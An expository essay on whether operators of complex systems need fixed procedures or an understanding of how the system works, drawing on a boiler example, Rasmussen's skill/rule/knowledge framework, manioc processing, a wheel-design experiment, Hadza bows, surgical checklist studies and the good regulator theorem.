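# Following procedures versus understanding the system: operating and supervising complex systems without knowing how they work inside

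## Procedures, mental models and the difference between them

Many people operate machines they only partly understand. A crew runs a reactor from gauges and alarms, a nurse sets an infusion pump, a pilot flies through computers that other people programmed, and office workers now hand tasks to AI systems. Since at least the 1950s, engineers and psychologists have studied what such people need to know. The competing answers include good instructions, an understanding of how the machine produces its results, and the judgement to tell when the instructions apply.

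### Relighting a boiler

Take an old gas boiler in the cellar of a rented house. It has a small permanent flame, the pilot, which lights the main burner whenever the house needs heat. The pilot has gone out, and the landlord has left a card on the casing:

1. Turn the gas knob to OFF and wait five minutes.
2. Turn the knob to PILOT.
3. Push the knob in, hold it there, and press the red button until a flame appears in the window.
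4. Keep holding the knob in for thirty seconds, then let go.
5. Turn the knob to ON.

The tenant is the boiler's *operator*, the person who acts on a system's controls to get a result. The card is a *procedure*, a fixed sequence of written or memorised actions for a stated situation. The tenant can follow it and get hot water even if she has never seen the inside of a boiler. This is *rote operation*, carrying out the steps without knowing how they produce the result. She knows the controls, the order of the steps and what success looks like in the window, but she doesn't know the reason for the five minutes or the thirty seconds.

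Her neighbour once owned the same model of boiler and knows what is behind the casing. Pushing the knob in holds a gas valve open, and the red button makes a spark beside the pilot. A metal probe next to the pilot flame, called a thermocouple, produces a small electric current when it is hot, and that current keeps the valve open after the knob is released. Holding the knob in for thirty seconds gives the probe time to heat up, and waiting five minutes lets unburnt gas drift away before anyone makes a spark.

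A *mental model* is what a person believes about a system and uses to predict what it will do. The neighbour has a *device model*, a mental model of the internal parts and how they connect.

On a good day nobody could tell the two apart, since they perform the same five actions and get the same flame. Now suppose that no flame appears at step 3. The tenant can press the button again, start the card over, or give up. If she keeps pressing with the knob held in, she is letting gas into the boiler, and the card has no warning about that. The neighbour reasons that a flame needs gas and a spark. He looks through the window for the spark. If he sees one, he goes upstairs and tries the kitchen hob, and if the hob is dead too, the gas is off at the meter and nothing he does to the boiler will help. (His knowledge has its own hazard. Someone who knows why the knob must stay in for thirty seconds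 also knows that a wedge would hold it in for good, which defeats the part that shuts off the gas when the flame dies. The tenant is less likely to think of it.)

The card works only if the pilot is out, the gas supply is on and the cellar does not smell of gas. Each of these is an *entry condition*, something that must be true of the system before a procedure applies. If the cellar smells of gas, the spark at step 3 could cause an explosion, so the tenant should leave and phone the emergency line. The landlord could print that condition at the top of the card, and the tenant could check it without a device model, but the landlord can print only the conditions he has thought of.

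He could also add a line at the bottom telling the tenant to turn the knob to OFF and phone a given number if the flame has not appeared after three tries. This is a *stop rule*, an instruction to halt, make the system safe and ask for help when a step cannot be done or gives an unexpected result. It makes the tenant much safer without teaching her anything about valves.

Some failures never trigger a stop rule. Suppose the tenant relights the boiler in December before going away for two weeks, so that the pipes will not freeze. Every step works, she sees the pilot burning through the window, and she leaves. But the pump that pushes hot water to the radiators has seized, and the pipes freeze. In a *silent failure* like this one, the operator carries out the steps correctly but they do not achieve their purpose, and she sees no sign of it. The neighbour might have caught it if his device model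 had included the pump and he had thought to feel a radiator. A sixth step on the card, "check that a radiator gets warm", would also have caught it.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

Much of the later literature describes these differences in terms that come from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. His 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* distinguishes three levels of human performance. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement that runs without conscious attention, such as pushing and turning the knob, and the person usually cannot describe how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a stored rule controls the sequence of actions, and the person can usually report the rule. It may come from past experience, earlier problem solving or someone else's instructions, which Rasmussen compares to a cookbook recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when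 no rule fits. The person then has to make the goal explicit, think of possible plans and test them, either by trial and error on the real system or in the head, using a mental model.

Rote operation from the card is rule-based, and the neighbour's reasoning about gas and sparks is knowledge-based. But the levels describe episodes of behaviour rather than kinds of people. The neighbour also works by rule when nothing goes wrong. When the flame fails to appear and the card has no more steps, the tenant has to work at the knowledge level, but she has very little knowledge to reason with and must rely mostly on trial and error.

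Rasmussen also noticed that people working by rule often never formulate the goal, because the situation triggers the rule. To correct course towards the goal along the way, they would need to understand how the system is responding, and he placed that activity one level up. This partly explains silent failure. The tenant was attending to the steps rather than to the goal of keeping the pipes warm.

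The same instrument reading can serve all three levels, as Rasmussen illustrated with a flowmeter on a pipe. An operator who continuously adjusts a valve to keep the needle at its set point is using the reading as what he called a signal. If the valve is shut and the needle is in the wrong place, the operator may follow a rule and recalibrate the meter. The reading is then a sign, meaning a cue for a known action. If the needle is still wrong after recalibration, the operator has to use the reading as a symbol and reason about what could be happening in the pipe, perhaps a leak.

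People find that last shift hard. Rasmussen quoted testimony to Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One had taken a high water-level reading to mean that the system held too much water, because that was its meaning in the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had foreseen. The reactor was actually losing water. Another operator recalled that the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to use, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

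Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, a paper on how to design control-room displays, argued that no level of behaviour is superior overall. Knowledge-based behaviour, which involves reasoning from a model, is slow and laborious and strains working memory, but it can cope with novelty. The two lower levels are fast and need little effort, but they work only in situations the person has learned to recognise. Vicente and Rasmussen cited an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged the size of an object either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic gave more answers that were exactly right, but the spread of the answers was more than ten times as wide. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but always close. Judging size is very different from running a control room, and Vicente and Rasmussen warned against generalising too far from such results,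 but the experiment does show that mistakes in reasoning can produce very large errors.

### How much of a model, and how good

The term "mental model" is hard to define. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed how researchers in several fields had used it and worried that the research would end up showing only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They therefore defined mental models by their use, as the mechanisms that enable people to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. The definition applies whether a person remembers the answer or calculates it. Rouse and Morris admitted that this does not fully separate a mental model from knowledge in general, but it does identify which knowledge matters.

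Under a definition like this, people can have mental models to different degrees. The tenant has a minimal one as soon as she expects the red button to produce a flame. Someone who knows which control affects which light, but not why, can predict a good deal. The neighbour knows the parts and their connections. A heating engineer also knows the physics, including why a hot thermocouple produces a current. The term "device model" comes from Kieras and Bovair (1983), who used it in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* to mean the user's knowledge of a system's internal mechanisms. They hypothesised, and went on to test by experiment, that such knowledge helps only when people can work out the operating steps from it, and that even very superficial knowledge can be enough for this. The neighbour's diagnosis fits this hypothesis, because he needed to know that the flame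 takes gas and a spark but didn't need any thermoelectric physics.

People can also know more than a memorised sequence of steps without knowing how a system works inside. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report for the US National Research Council, grades what software users know. Users at the lowest level have memorised sequences. Many users of one university computer system, for example, printed files by typing two lines of near-nonsense learned by heart, changing only the file name. Users at the next level know several methods for reaching a place in a document and choose between them by how far away it is. This takes some judgement about which procedure suits the situation, but no knowledge of how the software works. Only users at the top level know the components and internal processes, which allows them to explain a result or construct actions for a new task.

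A wrong model can also guide what people do. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats. Some understood that the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Others believed that it works like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster. This "valve theory" is false for the furnaces in question, which run at one speed. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held it, and he thought it might serve them well in daily life, since a person who turns the dial up when cold and down when hot does end up comfortable. He also had automatic records from New Jersey houses. In one house, somebody changed the setting at least hourly while anyone was awake. A believer in the valve theory might do this, but Kempton had not interviewed the household and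 conceded that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found inaccurate models of both thermostats and whole heating systems.

Experience does not reliably correct such errors. According to Rouse and Morris, several studies found that physics students kept mistaken everyday ideas about motion after being taught the correct theory, perhaps because daily life seldom contradicts them. An operator could likewise keep a wrong model if they have never encountered a situation that would expose it.

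### Who understands the system?

"Nobody understands this machine" can mean that the operator does not understand it, that the designer does not, or that no one does. Arguments about procedures often fail to distinguish these meanings.

The tenant does not know why she has to wait five minutes when using the boiler, but whoever wrote that step knew, and she benefits from that knowledge by following the card. The telephone is a larger example. As Kieras and Bovair pointed out, very few people know how the telephone system works, but almost everybody can use it.

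A designer may know every part of a plant and still not foresee a particular combination of faults. Vicente and Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of events in complex plants: familiar, unfamiliar but anticipated, and unanticipated. Events of the second kind, such as a pilot light going out once a year, are too rare to be familiar to operators, but designers have anticipated them and supplied a procedure or an automatic control. Designers have not foreseen events of the third kind, so operators have to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen held that these unanticipated events are the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems.

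Whether anyone understands the system is a separate question from whether the operator does. Rasmussen observed that rules can survive because they have worked in the past, so a procedure can be reliable even when nobody can explain it. A stop rule, however, is less useful when nobody understands the system. "Turn the knob to OFF and phone this number" is good advice largely because a heating engineer answers the phone. If no one understands the system better than the operator, stopping may still make things safe, but there is no one especially useful to call.

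The literature contains three views of what operators need. The first is that they need fixed steps, because a tested procedure with entry conditions and a stop rule gives them the benefit of expert knowledge and protects them from their own improvising. The second is that they need a working model of the system, because no procedure covers everything and a person without a model can neither recover from a surprise nor notice a silent failure. The third is that they mainly need the judgement to recognise whether the steps fit the situation, which neither the steps nor knowledge of the parts is enough to determine. Proponents of these views disagree about whether knowing how a device works makes people better at operating it, how often a correctly followed procedure fails without anyone noticing, and whether operators who depart from an ill-fitting procedure do more good than harm.

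## The case for following fixed steps

People who favour fixed steps argue that somebody has to understand the system, or at least to have tried the steps on it many times, but that this need not be the person at the controls. The tenant with the boiler would be no safer on an ordinary day if she knew why she waits five minutes. A landlord with a thousand tenants will probably prevent more accidents by spending a week on the card than on lectures about thermocouples.

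Steps can also help people who do understand the system. Someone may know that the gas has to clear and still press the button too soon, because the house is cold and the phone is ringing. *Safer and faster*, a June 2026 evaluation of a checklist for dental implants, says that clinicians often make errors despite having the knowledge to prevent them, so it helps to have a tool that works regardless of the user's experience. (The paper calls checklists remarkably effective against operations on the wrong part of the body. The analysis it cites estimated that a checklist could have prevented 21.1% of wrong-side errors, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves nearly four in five.) The case for steps is stronger under stress. Someone writing a procedure can work at a desk, consult colleagues and take a month over it, while the operator may have to act within seconds as an alarm sounds. Reasoning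 from a mental model is slow and strains the memory, as Vicente and Rasmussen noted.

Uniform work is easier to check. If every nurse counts the sponges at the same point in an operation, a colleague can see when a count has been missed. If each nurse worked from her own understanding of the risks, the colleague would first have to find out what she intended to do. Uniformity also helps whoever maintains the procedure. When a hundred tenants relight their boilers in the same way and ten of them get stuck at step 3, the landlord knows to examine that step. He would learn very little from ten failures if every tenant had improvised.

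Fixed steps also help because people often misdiagnose problems. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on the mistaken belief that the reactor held too much water. A procedure can avoid this risk by tying actions to what the operator can observe. In nuclear plants, symptom-based emergency procedures let the crew choose steps from instrument readings without identifying the cause. The tenant's rule about a smell of gas works the same way, since it applies whether the leak is in the boiler, the meter or the street.

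Finally, people who partly understand a system may skip a step that matters. The neighbour who knew why the knob must stay in was the one who might think of holding it in with a wedge. The best-known example comes from cooking.

### Manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds people in tropical places where little else grows well. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide when eaten. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints an account of how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare the root, from *The Secret of Our Success* by Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard. The women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days, then bake them into bread. The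 work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

The Tukanoans process the root without knowing the chemistry involved. Grating breaks the root open, so that cyanide starts to escape into the air. Washing and squeezing release more of it and rinse it away. Letting the root stand removes most of the small amount that remains, and heating removes nearly all of the rest. Mercier and Morin report in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages and found that it fell at each one until the amount was negligible.

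Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother decided to think for herself. She reasonably concludes that the long procedure exists to remove the bitter taste. She tries leaving steps out and finds that boiling alone removes it and also prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning. The short recipe passes every test she can run in her own kitchen, and it gives her hours more each day with her children. But enough cyanide remains to poison the family slowly. The damage, which can include goitre, nerve disorders and paralysis of the legs, appears only after years of eating food that tasted fine, and by then hardly anyone would connect it with a change in the cooking. She also can't learn from other people's mistakes, because the full procedure works so well that she has rarely or never seen a case of slow poisoning.

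Henrich calls steps like these *causally opaque*, meaning that a person cannot readily infer what each one does, how they relate or how much they matter. He argues that where many steps are opaque, people who copy their elders faithfully will outlive people who trust their own reasoning. A good procedure can build up over generations without anyone having designed or understood it, because people copy the healthier and more successful families around them.

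The mother in this story is imaginary, and Henrich's extracts do not include a real person who made her mistake. A reader's comment beneath Mercier and Morin's essay describes a similar case, quoting Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the district knew that cassava needed three days of processing, and no one had heard of anybody being poisoned. Then the harvest failed and the government began paying record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Mercier replied that these were not South Americans and that the symptoms sounded acute rather than slow. The farmers also knew the rule and broke it because they were hungry, not because they had reasoned that it was unnecessary. The outbreak is therefore good evidence that the steps matter, but little evidence about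 whether independent thought leads people to abandon them.

Mercier and Morin's main objection is that the Tukanoans may have ordinary reasons for every step. The early steps are hard work, but they obviously remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step, letting the manioc stand, takes time but almost no effort. Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether it changed the taste. She answered that the delay ferments the mixture, gives the bread a more sourdough flavour and improves its texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman makes it. Taste seems to guide the choice of crop as well. Wilson and Dufour (2017) report in *Toxic Varieties of Manioc in Amazonia* that most indigenous growers in the region prefer the more toxic forms as a staple despite the extra processing, and Mercier and Morin think this is partly because those forms are sweeter once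 processed. They concede that the Tukanoans might have acquired the taste for sour bread only because they had always let the manioc stand. They propose testing this by offering people from other cultures bread made with and without the delay.

If Mercier and Morin are right, the women in Henrich's story are not acting on blind faith, but a good part of his case survives. They would have a reason for the two-day wait, but not the one that makes it important for their health. That would make the protection precarious, because a family that came to like plainer bread would stop waiting and lose the protection without knowing they had ever had it.

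Tukanoans do not have the disorders that researchers associate with heavy cassava diets in Africa. An online comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, suggests that their metabolism may have evolved to clear cyanide. Processing is the more obvious explanation, since it reduces the measured cyanide to almost nothing.

Faithful copying preserves useless steps along with vital ones, as Henrich's own evidence illustrates. In experiments on overimitation, a participant watches someone open a puzzle box with a series of actions, some plainly useless, and then tries it. Children and adults tend to copy the useless actions too, even when alone and even when the experimenter has told them not to. When people pass on a tradition this way, no one can say which steps are useless and which are vital. The tradition will also tend to preserve whatever helps people survive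 and reproduce, which need not be the quickest way of doing the job.

Henrich also argues that understanding can sometimes spoil a procedure. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a hunter does best if he is unpredictable, but people are bad at being random on purpose. Henrich suggests that the cracks made the choice random for them. If the hunters had learned only that bones cannot predict anything, they would probably have dropped the ritual, returned to places they had recently hunted, and done worse. This is an interpretation rather than a measured result, and Henrich says only that the cracks were probably random. A hunter who also learned why unpredictability helps could keep using the bone, or use dice.

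### A wheel that nobody understood

Manioc processing developed long ago, and nobody can now observe how it happened. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi therefore tried in 2019 to watch a technology improve in the laboratory. They built a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit at any of twelve positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Participants had to find one that made the wheel go faster.

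According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, two things affect the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle give the wheel a low moment of inertia, so it takes less effort to set spinning. A high centre of mass gives it a stronger start, because the weight has further to fall. Moving a weight outwards to raise the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best wheels balance the two.

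The participants were French university students. In the basic version they formed 14 chains of five people, each working alone with five attempts. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Participants earned money for fast wheels and more money if the next person in the chain did well. After the five attempts, each participant looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Random guessing would give about 3.3 correct answers out of ten.

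The wheels got faster along the chains, but the students' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. The first people's wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour on their last attempt, or roughly 29 seconds for the metre. By the fifth person the average was 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would do about 154, so the chains had achieved around 70% of the available improvement. The average score on the ten pairs was 4.60 for the first people and 4.47 for the fifth.

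Derex and his colleagues also ran 14 chains in which each participant could write a short theory for the next one, completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at much the same rate as before. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received something irrelevant. Inheriting a theory about only one factor narrowed what people tried, and so what they could learn. Those with an inertia theory built compact, balanced wheels and did better on the questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. Those with a centre-of-mass theory showed the reverse pattern.

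The result supports the claim that a good design can emerge without anyone understanding it. It gives less support to the claim that explanations do not help, because the theories came from other students and most were wrong or incomplete. No group received a correct explanation from a physicist, and six people with a full theory are too few to show what effect one would have. The students also had some understanding of the wheel, since they scored above chance on the ten pairs and tended to put the centre of mass in the part of the wheel where it would help.

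The wheels also improved because people changed them. If each participant had copied the previous wheel exactly, the fifth would have been no faster than the first. The experiment supports copying with small variations when each variation is scored within half a minute and a bad one costs a little money. Someone has to try such variations for a procedure to improve, but not everyone who uses it has to.

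### What bow-makers know

Unlike the students with the unfamiliar wheel, the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania, depend on a tool for food: they hunt with bows. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood went to the Hadza to study the role of causal knowledge in making the bows, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). Harris and his colleagues interviewed skilled bow-makers about the trade-offs in a bow's design and compared their answers with the results of engineering tests.

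The bow-makers understood only some of the trade-offs, and some of their important design choices seemed to follow custom. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that men become better at making bows as they get older, but older men knew no more about how bows work than younger ones. The researchers found no evidence that men who knew more about this made better bows. So far this agrees with the wheel experiment, and Boyd, who worked on both studies, drew the same lesson from this one.

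Harris was more careful in Space War's printing of the same story. He says that complete causal understanding is unnecessary, but that the team also identified key aspects of Hadza bows and arrows that were more likely to be associated with causal knowledge. One school of thought holds that people invent good tools by reasoning about causes, and another that they accumulate them by copying. The Hadza results are compatible with both, since the bow-makers understand part of what they do and take the rest on trust.

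The interviews also have a limit that matters when drawing lessons for operators. A Hadza man makes the kind of bow his group has long made, from familiar materials, for familiar prey. The study compared what people knew with how well they did an established job. It did not test who would cope best if the usual wood ran out, when one would expect knowledge of the trade-offs to help.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

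The largest body of evidence on fixed steps comes from surgery. It tests a different part of the argument, because surgeons already understand the reasons for the steps, such as why every sponge must be removed from the patient. If a checklist helps in an operating theatre, it does so by getting people to do what they already know they should.

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) produced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud at three points in every operation. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the site, check for known allergies and make sure the blood oxygen monitor works. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon goes over the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the last hour. Before the patient leaves the room,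 the nurse confirms that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete and that any specimen has the right label.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, Toronto, London, New Delhi and a rural district of Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Atul Gawande, the senior researcher, called the results startling in Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) and urged hospitals to adopt the checklist without delay.

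The figures from before the surgical checklist are perhaps the best evidence that people need fixed steps because memory is unreliable. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety measures, including giving antibiotics at the right time, counting sponges and confirming the patient and site aloud. Trained teams carried out all six for only 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% with it. Correct timing of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals moved the injection from the ward, where delays were common, to the operating theatre.

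The evidence is weaker that the steps themselves saved the lives. One hospital in a rich country carried out all six measures for 94.1% of its patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, the largest drop among the four rich-country hospitals. The six measures cannot explain that drop. The checklist also made introductions and briefings routine, which may explain it, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how well teams kept to them. People may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Complication rates fell whether or not an observer was in the room, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, but the staff knew about the project either way. The study had no comparison hospitals that went without the checklist over the same months.

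At the other extreme, a hospital in a poorer country raised its rate of correctly timed antibiotics from 29.8% to 96.2% and its rate of sponge counts from zero to 92.4%. Its wound infection rate fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Here it is easy to see how the steps could have reduced infections.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where hospitals introduced surgical checklists between June 2008 and September 2010. From July 2010, the province required them to report publicly how often they used the lists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted its checklist with three months after, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the risk of complications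 barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more.

The study was large enough to detect a large effect. The plausible range for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which includes a modest benefit but falls far short of the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points were real, the checklist would prevent about one death in every 1,700 operations, which would easily justify a few minutes of talking.

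Urbach and colleagues considered several explanations for the large difference between the two studies, and the simplest is that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported completing it for at least 98% of operations after the first few months, but they supplied these figures themselves. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial, published alongside the study, in which the Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape questioned such figures. At a Dutch hospital that made the list compulsory, teams fully completed it for only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by about three-quarters for patients whose teams completed the whole list and did not fall for the others. Urbach and colleagues were right to warn against taking that contrast at face value, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely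 to skip the checklist.

Training may also explain why the results differed. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or had used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some educational programme. The first results may also have overstated the benefit. Thousands of hospitals have introduced checklists, and some will have improved by luck and been likely to publish for that reason.

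Fewer of the Ontario patients were also in danger to begin with. About 61% of their procedures were outpatient and a fifth were eye operations, while roughly 10% of procedures in the eight hospitals were outpatient. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's inpatients did not fall significantly either, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

Later research has not settled whether the checklist works. Urbach and colleagues had complained that no randomised trial had shown that it did. Two years later, de Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016), in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reviewed 25 studies, two of them randomised trials, and found inconsistent improvement. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications,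 but he rated confidence in them as critically low on a standard quality scale, and most of the studies they pooled were observational. A July 2026 review of heart surgery, *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, still favours the checklist, crediting it with structured conversation as well as verified steps. Better evidence could come from SurgPASS, a trial that would randomly allocate a preoperative checklist in low- and middle-income countries. Its registry entry, University of Birmingham's *Reducing Deaths After Surgery in Low- and Middle-income Countries*, describes only a pilot, which had not begun enrolling.

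Researchers also know little about what teams do when they "use" the list. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) notes that few publications describe it. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a June 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the list at all for 38% of emergency operations and had held the pause before the first cut in only 67%. The teams were often leaving out the list in emergencies, where it should help most according to the argument from stress.

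The checklist probably helps somewhat when a team goes through it in earnest, especially where basic steps were often missing before, but ordering hospitals to adopt it probably does much less. This is weaker support for fixed steps than Gawande's first announcement suggested. It also exposes a weakness in the argument that steps make work checkable, because a ministry can count completed forms much more easily than it can find out whether the surgeon was listening.

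### When the case is strongest

Fixed steps deserve the most trust when the system stays the same. A procedure is reliable because it worked in earlier trials, and those trials are evidence only if the system has not changed since. The chemistry of bitter manioc does not change between a grandmother's lifetime and her granddaughter's, so the granddaughter can rely on steps that neither of them could explain.

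Whoever writes the steps must also have foreseen the situation. The surgical checklist largely meets this condition because nearly every operation has an anaesthetic, a first cut and a departure from the room, so the same questions make sense each time. It contains no instructions for an artery in the wrong place. Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* adds that such lists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world, and a list that tried to cover every emergency could hardly be short or simple.

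Whoever revises the steps needs to learn quickly whether they achieve their purpose. The students with the wheel had a score after every run. A Tukanoan mother would have to wait years to see the effect of a change, so no one person could safely improve the recipe, and improvement had to come from the slow comparison of many families over generations. Ontario's health ministry had prompt figures on how often hospitals completed the checklist, but it needed a separate study to learn that the patients were doing no better.

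The harm a bad improvisation could do also matters. The students could experiment safely, and their wheels got faster because they did. A mother who experiments with manioc risks her children's health and may never recognise the result. When mistakes are that harmful, it makes sense for whoever writes the procedure to experiment on a trial batch, with a way to measure the cyanide, and for the cook to copy every step.

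## The case for understanding how the system works

People who think operators need a working model of the system reply that the system may change and the steps may not cover every situation. Someone working by rote, they argue, may not notice when the steps no longer fit. They also doubt that people will keep following steps whose purpose they do not know.

If damp rots the landlord's card in the boiler example, nobody can read how long to hold the knob in. The tenant lets go too early, the flame dies, and she has no idea why. The neighbour knows that the probe has to get hot, so he tries again and holds the knob for longer. He could also work out from his model of the boiler that stray gas must clear before anyone makes a spark, but not that the wait should be five minutes.

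A model is also compact. If a boiler has ten parts and each can either work or fail, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and no landlord will write instructions for them all. Someone who knows how the parts connect can work out what a given combination would look like when it arises. (Parts usually fail one at a time, so a card with ten extra lines would cover most real breakdowns. The model earns its keep when several things go wrong together.)

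Some dangers come from actions that nobody thought to put on the card. Suppose the tenant considers taping over the draughty grille in the cellar to save heat. The neighbour knows that the burner draws its air through the grille, so he can predict that blocking it would starve the flame and might fill the house with carbon monoxide, even though he has never seen anyone try it.

Understanding also matters when people are in a hurry. Suppose the landlord adds a line asking the tenant to phone his office before she starts, so that he can keep a log. On a cold night she decides to skip a step. The phone call and the five-minute wait both seem like nuisances to her, and the wait takes longer. If she doesn't know that the wait prevents an explosion, she may skip it.

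Henrich's imaginary Tukanoan mother made a similar choice. She went wrong because she had a false idea of what the steps were for, though Henrich tells her story as a warning against thinking for oneself. If she had known that poison remains after the bitterness has gone, she would have had a reason to keep the full procedure. An incomplete reason for a rule may be more dangerous than no reason, because people use it to decide when they can ignore the rule.

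### The good regulator theorem

These arguments hold that a model of the system is useful, but *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that one is necessary. Conant and Ashby meant their theorem to cover both air traffic control and the brain, and Rouse and Morris cited it to support the idea that much human behaviour is hard to explain without mental models.

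Conant and Ashby define a regulator as anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. The system's state *s* and the regulator's action *r* together determine the outcome *z*. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator makes this entropy as small as possible.

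Take a house with three kinds of weather, each equally common, and a boiler with three settings. The table gives the resulting indoor temperature.

| Weather | High | Low | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 20°C | 15°C | 10°C |
| Cool | 25°C | 20°C | 15°C |
| Mild | 30°C | 25°C | 20°C |

Leaving the boiler on low gives temperatures of 15, 20 and 25 degrees equally often, an entropy of about 1.58 bits. Setting it to high in freezing weather, low in cool weather and off in mild weather gives 20 degrees every day, so the entropy is zero.

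The proof shows that an optimal regulator can vary its action in a given state of the system only if the result stays the same. Suppose that on freezing days a regulator sometimes uses the high setting and sometimes the low, so that the house is sometimes at 20 degrees and sometimes at 15. Always using the setting that leads to whichever of those temperatures is more common overall would make the outcomes less varied and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator could still alternate between two off switches on the boiler, but Conant and Ashby called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Removing that variation leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*. They called a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

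But the whole rule fits on a card: high when it is freezing, low when it is cool, off when it is mild. A tenant who looks out of the window and follows the card regulates this house perfectly without needing to know that the boiler heats water. The "model" the theorem requires is in the procedure. Somebody had to get the card right, but they could have done it by trying all nine combinations of weather and setting and writing down the best three. Conant and Ashby allowed for this, remarking that a model may simply develop as people improve the regulator. The theorem therefore cannot settle the argument between the tenant and the neighbour.

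The theorem also takes the table as given. If the landlord installs a more powerful boiler, the old card may overheat the house, and the theorem doesn't cover who will notice or how they will write a new card. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either, because a heating system that held the house at five degrees in all weather would keep entropy at its minimum.

The original paper on the good regulator theorem has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it proves what its title claims, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024). Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the theorem's definition of an internal model is loose enough to include systems that do not use one. Wentworth (2021), in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, similarly objects that the proof gives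 the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a device that merely copied its input to its output could count as a model.

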